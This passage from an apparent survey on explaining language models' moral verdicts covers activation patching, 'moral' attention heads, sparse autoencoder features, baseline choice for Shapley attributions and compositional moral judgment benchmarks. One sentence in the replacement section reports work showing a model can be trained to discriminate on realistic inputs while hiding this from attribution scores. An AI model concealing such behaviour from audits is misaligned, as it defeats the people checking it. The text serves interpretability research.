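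An effect measured in the intact model may change once something else changes, and compensation is one example of this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why patching one component at a time generally can't test for such changes. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A makes B recompute its output from the new input, while patching B leaves A's output as it was. Neither experiment changes A while setting B to a chosen value, so both miss any interaction that appears only in such combinations. In an idealised case with linear connections and formulas of up to the third degree, patching one component at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible formulas with two components and 71.4% with five.

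The remedy is to patch A and then run the model twice, once with B's original output and once with a replacement. These runs and the two where A is unchanged give a two-by-two table like the one for the missed lift. Kadu and colleagues tried this on a pair of connected heads in the name-completion circuit. Changing A altered B's effect by a median of only 2.6%, a result they describe as exploratory. Some interactions between components are therefore small, even in the circuit where the backups mattered so much.

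### Are any attention heads specifically moral?

According to Liga and colleagues, a head that changes moral verdicts might respond to moral content, the evaluation of conduct by any standard, or the word "morally". Moral prompts contain all three, so the team wrote pairs of phrases, each with a better and a worse version, to separate the three.

| Standard | Number of pairs | Example (better / worse) |
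|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
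| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 candidate pairs, and the 227 in the table passed. On a scale from 0 to 3, their moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. The team then tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone. The score was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones.

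For each pair, they ran the worse version with one head's output copied from the better version. They focused on ten heads per model that had changed moral answers in an earlier search. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller in moral pairs (ratio 0.90, interval 0.84 to 0.96). The heads that change moral answers therefore contribute about as much to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as they do to moral judgments.

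Comparing the raw effects would have suggested the opposite. In the earlier search, which compared moral pairs with descriptive controls, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. So many heads are unlikely to specialise in morality, and almost all effects were larger on those pairs. Ignoring signs, the effects of all the heads added up to 3.5 on an average moral pair and 1.6 on an average control. A head responsible for a tenth of each total would have an effect of 0.35 on the moral pair and 0.16 on the control, so it would look more than twice as important for morality. Dividing each effect by its total gives the head the same share in both cases.

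In that search, the top head's share was still significantly larger on moral pairs in 11 of the 14 models, by a factor of 1.9 to 6.7. But the controls ended in phrases like "is typically" and used different answer words, so the difference could have come from the form of the prompt rather than its moral content. The team also used the same pairs to choose the heads and to measure them, which favours heads that did well on those pairs by chance. On the new pairs, which used other norms as the comparison and kept the same wording around every phrase, the ten heads were no longer selective for moral content.

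They also checked whether they had picked the wrong heads. Ten heads chosen on half of the new moral pairs favoured the remaining moral pairs by a ratio of only 1.04 when the prompt included "morally". Ten heads chosen on half of the other norms favoured the rest of those norms by 1.01, so selecting heads for morality worked no better than selecting them for other norms.

The effects of single heads need not add up to their joint effect, so a head's share is not a share of the verdict. Liga and colleagues therefore also replaced the outputs of all ten heads with averages at once. With the word "morally" in the prompt, this removed a median of 23% of the difference between better and worse versions for moral pairs and 28% for pairs about other norms. They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an established benchmark. Replacing the ten heads' outputs removed 37% to 39%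 of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

The heads matter less consistently when the answer is not an evaluative word. When models chose between the better and worse versions by answering A or B, removing these heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. The heads also matter for more than conduct. Without the word "morally", they accounted for the same share for phrases about luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, as for phrases about norms.

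These pairs vary one thing at a time, so they can't show how the heads combine two considerations. To find out, a researcher could patch the heads in all four versions of the missed-lift scenario and check whether their effect on the promise's contribution changes when someone is stranded.

### Features that follow the word "morally"

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for *features* instead. They train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates a model's hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Each vector is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to a recognisable concept. Liga and colleagues used 14 sparse autoencoders for seven of their models, and each autoencoder had between 37 and 222 features that separated moral from neutral prompts.

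Most of these features responded to the last word of the prompt. In one set, changing the last word of moral prompts from "morally" to "typically" reduced the features' average activity from 0.150 to 0.007, and ending neutral prompts with "morally" raised it from 0.001 to 0.096. On the new pairs, descriptive phrases such as the one about the harvest produced 70% to 99% as much activity as moral phrases when "morally" came next. A high attribution score for these features would therefore mostly reflect the question rather than the details of the case.

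This does not show that the models lack moral features, because the sets of features could easily have been missing one that distinguished comforting a child from mocking one. The sets reconstructed individual prompts fairly well but captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions in a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 sets reconstructed that difference less accurately, on average, than assuming there was none.

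The models represent what kind of norm a phrase involves. After five examples, all 14 models could complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of" with a suitable word, such as "morality" or "manners". The kind of norm they gave the highest probability matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple classifier could also recover the kind of norm from the output of the ten heads in 83% of cases, but it did equally well with ten random heads.

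To check that topic alone did not explain this, the team wrote pairs of nearly identical phrases, one about harm to others and one about harm to oneself. For example, driving without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while driving without fastening your own is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral phrase 90% of the time.

The information that distinguishes moral from other standards has only a small effect on the models' verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or exchanging the hidden-state direction that carries this information weakened the preference for the morally better version by 2% to 11%, and weakened other preferences less or not at all. A different direction, computed from acceptable and unacceptable versions of non-moral pairs, had a much larger effect: adding it raised the scores of moral, other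 normative and descriptive phrases by 40% to 240% of the usual difference between versions. These models therefore distinguish moral from other standards but evaluate by all of them in much the same way. They are far smaller than current leading models, and the experiments had them complete short phrases rather than reason about a case.

### Earlier searches for moral neurons and directions

Most earlier studies did not compare morality with other norms. As Liga and colleagues summarise them, Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) called neurons moral if their activity differed between moral and immoral statements, using neutral statements as controls. Liga and Yu (2025) looked for neurons that differed most between opposite moral prompts, and Li and colleagues (2026) looked for features that correlated with the moral dimensions of labelled text. Intervening on such components can change moral answers,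 but so can intervening on components used in all kinds of evaluation. These studies may therefore have found components that cause moral verdicts but are not specific to morality.

Automatic descriptions of neurons are even weaker evidence. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined the neurons that an interpretability tool listed for 54 moral prompts. About 5% had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third by activity in trolley problems, compared with ninth in other prompts. The team did not intervene on the neurons, and they caution against concluding that ethics plays a small role because few neurons have ethics labels, or that a neuron affects the verdict because it ranks high.

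Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did include another kind of norm in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological account on which morality rests on several distinct foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they subtracted the average hidden state for contrasting scenarios, such as violations of social conventions, from the average for violations of that foundation. The resulting directions separated moral from conventional content in all seven base models they tested. Adding a direction to the hidden state shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire, and the shift was close to proportional to the amount added in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

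These results are compatible with those of Liga and colleagues, because a model can represent care and fairness separately and still use the same heads to turn either into a verdict. Adding a direction also tests something different from removing it. If adding "care" makes a model endorse statements about care, the direction is enough to influence the answers, but the model might reach its ordinary verdicts without it. The same interventions shifted answers about political ideology and general values. Yu and colleagues see this as support, since the shifts matched known links between moral and political attitudes, but it also means the directions affect much more than moral judgment.

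In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a classifier for each of six foundations, the five above plus liberty, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The foundations therefore share something, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional intensity.

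He also trained classifiers on dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations explained 2.7 times as much of each dilemma's direction as those for mismatched foundations did, but they left most of it unexplained. This could mean that the model represents a conflict as more than a combination of the two foundations. But each classifier had 2,049 parameters and was trained on only 20 dilemmas and their neutral counterparts, so some of the unexplained part could be noise.

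### Moral value in judgments of grammar and price

If a model evaluates everything in a similar way, moral value might affect unrelated judgments. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found several examples in *Value Entanglement*. They asked models to rate the grammar of sentences that varied independently in how moral their content was and how many errors they contained. Qwen2.5 7B gave the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" a grammar score of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Across the whole set, its grammar ratings correlated at about 0.4 with people's moral ratings, while people's grammar and moral ratings were almost unrelated.

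Price ratings showed the same problem, as models tended to value a watch or clock more highly if it appeared in a story about a good deed. The closed models tested largely kept a story's morality from affecting their grammar ratings, but some, including GPT-5.4 nano, let it affect their price ratings. A shared evaluation pathway could explain why moral value affects other ratings, but not why bad grammar and cheap objects had little effect on moral ratings.

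Cho and colleagues then intervened on the direction in the hidden state that separated good from bad deeds. Removing the direction had not worked reliably in tests on moral ratings, so they used a double-strength version of the removal, which reverses the moral signal. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and it also improved the grammar ratings. The better price ratings show that the moral direction affects them, but because the signal was reversed rather than removed, they don't show how much the direction contributed before the intervention.

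## The choice of baseline

An attribution explains the difference between the verdict on the actual case and the verdict on the *baseline*, the case or mix of cases the researcher compares it with. For the missed lift, the baseline has mostly been a no-show with no promise and no one stranded. Other baselines give the promise and the stranding quite different Shapley values.

| Baseline | Probability of "wrong" | Promise | Stranding |
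|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Promised, not stranded | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Stranded, no promise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Even mix of all four cases | 0.205 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The model and the case are the same in every row. In the second row, the promise gets zero because the baseline also contains it, so it can't explain why the two verdicts differ. That row explains why the model judges this broken promise more harshly than one that left nobody stranded. It doesn't show that the model ignores promises, since removing this one would lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.20.

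For the even mix, we treat a fact we have not yet added as unknown and average the verdicts with and without it. The probability is 0.205 when both facts are unknown, 0.30 when we know only about the promise, 0.35 when we know only about the stranding, and 0.50 when we know about both. The promise therefore adds 0.095 if we add it first and 0.15 if we add it second, or 0.12 on average. Using each of the four cases as the baseline in turn gives the promise scores of 0.19, 0, 0.30 and 0, which have the same average.

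### Looking for a neutral baseline

Many researchers want a baseline that contains no information. For images, a common choice is a completely black picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that integrated gradients then give black pixels a score of zero, even when those pixels make up the animal in the picture. With a baseline of any other single colour, pixels of that colour get a score of zero instead. The paper also describes a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero is a poor way to represent missing information for this model, because a blood sugar of zero would be fatal. With that baseline, a patient who really had a blood sugar of zero would get a score of zero for it.

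The nearest equivalent for a language model is an empty story, or word vectors made of zeros. A model asked "Was this wrong?" without a story still assigns some probability to "wrong". If that probability were 0.30, only 0.20 of the verdict on the missed lift would be left for the attribution to explain. The 0.30 might reflect only a tendency to answer such questions with "wrong".

A short, uneventful story seems more natural, but someone has to decide what counts as uneventful. Every version of the missed lift so far includes the driver's failure to turn up, so that failure has never received a share. Suppose the baseline is instead a driver who does turn up, and the probability of "wrong" is 0.01 whenever he does. With three facts to score, the no-show gets 0.21, the stranding 0.16 and the promise 0.11. The no-show is now the most important fact, because in this model the other two matter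 only if the driver stays at home. (The calculation also needs a story in which he arrives and the passenger is stranded anyway, perhaps because the car breaks down.)

The baseline could also be an average of many inputs. But the average of thousands of photographs is a grey blur, and the average of the four missed-lift cases contains half a promise and half a stranding, which nobody could write as a story. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing whole cases from a collection, using each as a baseline, and averaging the resulting scores, since each baseline is then a readable case. But they then have to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out.

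That choice matters because facts that are common in the collection get low scores. If nine in ten stories contained a promise, and half of the passengers were stranded whether or not there was one, the promise would score only 0.02, even though the model would respond to promises exactly as before. Harm could likewise get a low score in a collection of criminal cases just because nearly all of them involve harm.

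Performance tests don't identify a best baseline either. Sturmfels and colleagues used several baselines to score the pixels of 1,000 images, then removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the model's output fell. Baselines made from training images or random colours did well. A blurred image did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can do better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels.

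Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found a similar problem when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. They proved that this can happen even for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. Integrated gradients are among the best methods if the test replaces pixels with zeros, but the plain gradient is better if the test adds random noise to them.

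Sturmfels and colleagues warn against choosing a baseline because its scores look sensible. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in images altered so that the brightness of one corner indicated the digit, and the network relied on that corner. An attribution method correctly highlighted the corner, but a simple edge detector, which did not use the network at all, produced a more convincing picture by outlining the digit. A researcher who chose a baseline because it gave plausible scores to harm and promises would make the same mistake, by assuming that the model already judges as people do.

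People who use the scores may also prefer a different baseline from the one that does best in tests. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study of fraud analysts and others, the eight versions of the Shapley value differed only in how they represented missing features. Setting missing features to zero gave the best result on a deletion test, but participants rated the resulting explanations the least clear of the eight.

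### Marginal and conditional replacement

When the baseline is a collection of cases, the researcher also has to decide how to fill in the facts not yet added. *Marginal replacement* draws them from the whole collection, while *conditional replacement* draws them only from cases that share the facts already added. In the found stories about missed lifts, half of all passengers were stranded, but 80% of those with a promise were. If only the promise has been added, marginal replacement fills in stranding 50% of the time and conditional replacement 80% of the time.

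Suppose a model ignores promises and assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.50 if the passenger is stranded and 0.10 if she is not. The two kinds of replacement give these results for a case with both a promise and a stranded passenger.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither fact known | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability with only the promise known | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Probability with only the stranding known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
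| Probability with both known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Score of the promise** | 0 | 0.06 |
| **Score of the stranding** | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Conditional replacement gives the promise a positive score because learning about the promise makes a stranding more likely. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes a more extreme case, in which two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Conditional replacement gives each feature half the credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the same point with features that need not always match.

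Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, marginal replacement sets it to a chosen value and leaves the others distributed as they usually are. This is like editing a promise into stories, whereas conditional replacement is like comparing found stories with and without one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also takes a causal approach and concludes that nobody should use conditional replacement when features are correlated.

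Marginal replacement can create incoherent cases. Suppose some stories in the collection say that the driver forgot his promise. Marginal replacement may put that sentence into a story with no promise, and the model then has to judge someone for forgetting a promise he never made. Its answer is poor evidence of how it treats real promises. The incoherence also makes deception possible. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial combinations that some attribution methods produce, so the discrimination doesn't show up in the scores.

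In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default and used Shapley values to rank each borrower's features. They then set the top-ranked features to average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they used the ranking from marginal replacement, so that ranking would be more useful to someone who wanted to change the model's decision.

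The other experiment simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes affecting the responses. Conditional replacement was better at finding those 40 genes. The model had used only some of the genes in each correlated group, and conditional replacement gave credit to the others too. That is useful when the goal is to learn about biology and the model is only a tool for doing so.

When an attribution method credits a feature that the model doesn't use, that credit can also be a useful warning. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without using body mass index, and conditional replacement still gave the index a positive score because it was correlated with features such as waist size. Kumar and colleagues note that some researchers want this behaviour because it can reveal that a model uses a proxy for something it should ignore, such as a lender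 using postcodes as a proxy for race. Someone checking whether a model's moral verdicts vary with a person's ethnicity might want such a warning even if the stories never mention ethnicity.

Marginal replacement is the better choice for finding out which considerations the model itself treats as relevant, because it assigns zero attribution to a fact the model ignores. A researcher who writes the stories can also prevent most of the incoherence. For example, they can write "he lost track of time" instead of "he forgot his promise", so that the sentence makes sense with or without a promise.

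### What replaces a harm?

A table of facts can represent the absence of a stranding with a zero, but a researcher who removes the stranding from a story has to decide what to write instead. The researcher could leave out how the passenger got home, say that she got home easily, or say that the missed lift worked out well for her. The following table uses each of these as the alternative to being stranded. When she is stranded, the probability of "wrong" is always 0.50 with a promise and 0.20 without one.

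| In place of the stranding | Probability with a promise | Probability without | Promise score | Stranding score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her journey | 0.42 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| She got home easily | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | +0.22 |
| She got home easily and met a future employer on the way | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.32 | +0.26 |

The second row is the usual missed-lift example, and the probabilities in the third are invented. The first row uses the earlier assumption that when the story doesn't mention stranding, the model assigns it an 80% chance if there was a promise and 20% if there wasn't. With that omission as the baseline, the promise gets three times as much credit as the stranding, and the two facts seem to weaken each other's effect. When the baseline instead states that no harm occurred, the stranding gets more credit, and the facts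 seem to strengthen each other's effect.

The model fills in the missing information with whatever usually goes with a promise, which amounts to conditional replacement even if the researcher has avoided that method. Part of the promise's score of 0.33 therefore comes from its role as evidence that the passenger was stranded.

Picard and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for images. They wanted a replacement that removed information without making the image look unnatural to the network. None of the usual replacements did both, though a replacement they designed for each network came closer. In a moral story, leaving out how the passenger got home reads naturally, but the model may still infer an answer. Stating that the passenger got home without difficulty prevents that inference but adds a reassurance that the original story did not contain.

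To measure what a harm contributes, the best comparison is usually a story stating that no harm occurs. A story with a benefit is less suitable, because the score then mixes the effect of removing the harm with that of adding something good. But people may disagree about whether a change removes a harm or adds a benefit. Suppose that without the lift the passenger has an ordinary half-hour walk home. Someone who thinks the driver owed her the lift may see the walk as a harm, while someone who thinks of lifts as favours may see the walk as normal and the lift as a benefit. They would therefore choose different stories to represent "no harm".

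The promise raises the same difficulty. Its absence could mean that the story mentions no promise, that the driver had said nothing about coming, or that he had told the passenger he would not come. Telling her he would not come gives her a chance to make other plans, so comparing that case with a promise changes more than whether he made a commitment.

### Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems

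Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that even a correctly calculated score, with a known baseline, can be useless for predicting what happens if a feature changes slightly. Their main result applies to any method that satisfies two axioms, as integrated gradients and the standard Shapley methods do:

- *Completeness*: as before, the scores add up to the total change from the baseline.
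- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Suppose the passenger waited two hours, and someone wants to know whether a slightly longer wait would make the verdict harsher. In one model, the probability of "wrong" rises steadily from 0.10 for no wait to 0.50 at two hours, and continues to rise. In another, it rises from 0.10 to a peak of 0.60 at one hour, then falls to 0.50 at two hours and continues to fall. If the wait is the only feature and the baseline is no wait, completeness gives it a score of 0.40 in both models, so the score can't show whether a slightly longer wait would raise or lower the probability. Linearity allows the same construction when the model has other features.

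The theorem treats the user's task as a choice between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the actual case, such as "rising" and "falling". *Specificity* is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of accepting the second when that is true. If the user relies only on the score, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both are worst-case values, taken over all the models that fit each hypothesis. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the user has no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

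The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest. It also assumes a rich class of models, in which any behaviour near the case can be combined with many different behaviours further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not. Because the guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, the theorem does not show that scores mislead about most models.

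Bilodeau and colleagues also studied less extreme cases, using a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then tested networks trained on eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed scores for 20 examples. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum, but results with both were often near chance. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some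 of the tables, though no method did well on the images. The networks were small, but larger ones are also rich enough for the theorem to apply.

These results carry over directly to moral considerations that come in degrees, such as the length of a wait or the amount of money lost. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also extends to features with discrete values, provided each feature has more than a few. A promise that is either present or absent has only two values, so one cannot ask what happens when it increases slightly.

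When a feature has only two values, its score can equal its true effect exactly. If only the promise differs from the baseline, completeness makes its score equal to the effect of adding it. If several facts differ but the model adds their effects without any interaction, each fact's Shapley value against a baseline without them is also its true effect. The absence of interactions does not guarantee a correct score for features that vary by degrees, as the two waiting-time models show, since each has only one feature and therefore no interactions.

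When the facts interact, readers again can't tell from the scores alone what would happen if a fact were removed, because the "both needed" and "either suffices" models give each fact the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out. In an example with ten pixels, they calculate that detecting sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms would take about 20,000 runs. With ten facts that are either present or absent, 1,024 runs are enough to measure the effect of every possible addition or removal.

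### Is it enough to state the baseline?

Sarpong and Commey think that dependence on the baseline is usually not a failure. In their example, a model multiplies two features that both equal 1. If the baseline is 0 for both features, integrated gradients gives each a score of 1/2. If the baseline is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the scores are 0 and 1. Each result is correct for its baseline. They see a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline or presents the scores as the only possible ones.

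Their reporting checklist is meant to prevent this. It asks researchers to report:

1. the model and the output they are explaining
2. the features and how they grouped them
3. the baseline
4. how they represented missing features
5. the path, or the way they sampled combinations of features
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximations used and the uncertainty they cause
8. the results of basic checks, such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised
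9. measures of how well the scores reflect the model and how stable they are
10. known failures that could affect the result

For the missed lift, most of this takes only a few lines to state. The output is the probability of "wrong", the features are two stated facts, the baseline is a no-show with neither fact, and the Shapley values are computed exactly from four verdicts. A reader who knows this won't confuse the promise's score of 0.19 with the 0.30 it gets against a different baseline.

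The defence is convincing as long as the baseline is a fixed set of numbers, as in their example. But a baseline written in words can be interpreted differently by different models. Suppose a second model gives the same verdicts as the first on all four explicit versions of the missed lift, but assigns a 50% chance to stranding when the story doesn't mention it, whether or not there was a promise. If the alternative to stranding is a story that doesn't mention it, the promise gets 0.245 in this model and 0.332 in the first. Two researchers could report the same baseline word for word and conclude that one model gives more weight to promises, when the models differ only in how they fill in missing information.

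A baseline that expresses a moral view is also a problem. A person who thinks the driver was obliged to come would naturally compare the case with one in which he did, so the explanation would mainly be about his failure to show up. Someone who thinks he was free to stay at home unless he had promised would use the no-show as the baseline, and the explanation would then be about the promise and the stranding. Both could complete the checklist honestly. Stating the baseline shows where they disagree, but it does not help a reader decide which comparison to accept. A summary such as "the model cares more about harm than about promises" leaves out the comparison.

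In the missed-lift case, that summary is true if the baseline is a no-show with neither fact, but false if the baseline is a stranding without a promise. A researcher who tried several baselines could report only the one that gave the ranking they preferred and still satisfy the third item. It would be better to choose the baselines before seeing any scores, include those that people on each side of a moral dispute would choose, and report all the results.

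Some conclusions hold whichever baseline is used. In the missed lift case, neither fact has a negative score under any baseline considered here, because each fact raises the probability of "wrong" whether or not the other is present. The ranking of the two facts, however, depends on the baseline. Publishing all four verdicts lets readers choose the baseline as well as the scale.

Even if the verdicts are published, readers can still dispute the wording of the four stories. If the alternative to a stranding is "she got home easily", the researcher should explain why they chose that over an ordinary half-hour walk, and should preferably test the walk as well. If replacing the easy trip with the walk raised the probability of "wrong" after a broken promise from 0.10 to 0.25, the stranding's effect in that case would fall from 0.40 to 0.25, and readers could decide for themselves whether the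 walk counts as a harm.

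## How language models combine moral considerations in experiments

The probabilities in the missed-lift table are invented, so they can't show whether real models' verdicts contain interactions large enough to matter. Several recent experiments are relevant, although few tested combinations of considerations directly.

### Judging people by two acts

The closest match is Moral Composition Arena, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* In it, a model repeatedly judges which of two people is morally better. In the first stage, the prompt describes one act by each person, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The 229 acts come mostly from published psychology studies and cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the second stage, the prompt describes two acts by each person. The team built 160 of these two-act profiles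 by pairing acts that concern different values. The pairs draw on 20 of the acts, four for each value: an extreme virtue, a minor virtue, a minor wrong and an extreme wrong.

In tests in May 2026, four American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and six Chinese models (Qwen3.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) made 29,134 choices in total. The models are recent but no longer the strongest available.

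The team converted the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. Everyone starts at 1000, and the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, with more points for a surprising win. The expected probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so adding Elo ratings is like adding log-odds in different units.

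If a model simply added up a person's acts, the sum of the two acts' ratings would predict the profile's rating. The sum predicted it fairly well, explaining 73% of the variance on average, with a range from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash.

But the models' ratings departed from simple addition. All ten models rated profiles that combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong higher than profiles that combined two minor virtues, by an average of 35 points (95% confidence interval 24.5 to 43.0). An example of the first kind is someone who pulled a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and who also had drinks with a colleague during working hours without the boss knowing. An example of the second is someone who enforced a rule and gave away a spare sandwich. On average, the ratings of the separate acts sum to 2119 for the first kind and 2120 for the second, so a judge who added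 them would rate the two kinds alike. By the formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, although this is a rough conversion because each profile appeared in only 15.

The ten models' ratings favoured the same profile in all five pairs of this kind. When 25 people judged the same pairs, they chose that profile 62% of the time, and the confidence interval included 50%.

The premium for extreme acts is not an obvious artefact. If an act wins every comparison, the comparisons can't measure how far ahead it is, so its rating may be too low. Most such acts were extreme, but dropping the profiles that contained them raised the premium to 43 points. The labels are debatable, since the "minor" virtues include volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic. But when the team ignored group averages and compared only profiles whose sums differed by at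 most 20 points, the premium was 40 points. The main remaining doubt is that the team tested only five extreme virtues, and the confidence intervals don't account for how the result might differ with another five.

### What a good additive fit leaves open

An additive description can explain 73% of the variance even when the underlying rule is far from additive, so that figure is not strong support for addition. In the missed lift, 46% of the rise in probability comes from the interaction, yet the best additive description of the four probabilities explains 91% of their variance. That description predicts 0.445 for the full case and −0.035 for the bare case, which is not a possible probability. In the "both needed" model, neither fact has any effect without the other, and an additive description still explains 67% of the variance. Any rule in which each consideration usually pushes in one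 direction will look mostly additive by this measure.

The unexplained 27% is equally hard to interpret, because some of it is random error in the ratings. To find out how much the rating procedure distorts the results, Zhang and colleagues simulated an additive judge, which used each model's ratings of the single acts and always chose the person with the higher total. They then ran its choices through both stages, ten times for each model.

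For this judge, a profile's rating should rise by one point for every point in the sum. The procedure recovered an average slope of 0.973, slightly below the true value. The real models' average slope was 0.862, or 0.889 after correcting for this error, so their ratings of people vary less than the sums of the acts would predict. The correction is approximate because real models, unlike the simulated judge, sometimes give inconsistent answers. The team used the simulation to check the slope but not the premium for extreme acts. Comparing profiles in the same way using the simulated choices would show whether the procedure can produce a premium by itself.

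The premium also does not prove that the acts *interact*. Suppose that, on its own, an extreme virtue rates 150 points above average, a minor virtue 60 above and a minor wrong 30 below. An extreme virtue and a minor wrong then sum to 120, as do two minor virtues. If the extreme virtue counted for 185 regardless of the act it was paired with, the premium would be 35 without any interaction. Detecting an interaction would require checking whether replacing a minor virtue with an extreme one adds as much next to a minor wrong as next to a minor virtue. The 160 profiles include the combinations needed for this.

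One exploratory result is weak evidence that a value's weight depends on which other value it is paired with. For each pair of values, the team calculated how many steps of intensity in one value were worth one step in the other. Compared directly, a step of loyalty was worth 1.57 steps of care. But a step of loyalty was also worth 1.37 steps of fairness, and a step of fairness was worth 1.51 steps of care, which implies that a step of loyalty is worth 2.07 steps of care. If the weights were fixed, the two figures would match. However, each rate is based on only 16 profiles, so the difference could be noise.

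Two-act profiles also can't distinguish adding from averaging, because the average of two numbers is always half their sum. The two rules give different results when people have different numbers of acts. Learning that a rescuer also gave away a sandwich raises the rescuer's standing with a judge who adds but lowers it with a judge who averages, even though the gift by itself counts in a person's favour. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which averaging described well how people judge character from several traits. If models average too, whether a minor virtue raises or lowers a person's rating depends on what else the person has done. Comparing people with one act to people with two would show which rule a model follows.

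### Conjoint experiments and average effects

Many studies of moral judgment use *conjoint experiments*, which vary several attributes of a case at random and ask respondents to choose between cases. These studies usually report the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is how much changing one attribute changes the probability that respondents choose a case, averaged over the experiment's distribution of the other attributes.

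The best-known example is the Moral Machine, published in 2018, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people made 39.61 million choices. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth was 0.49, meaning people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger character than the older one.

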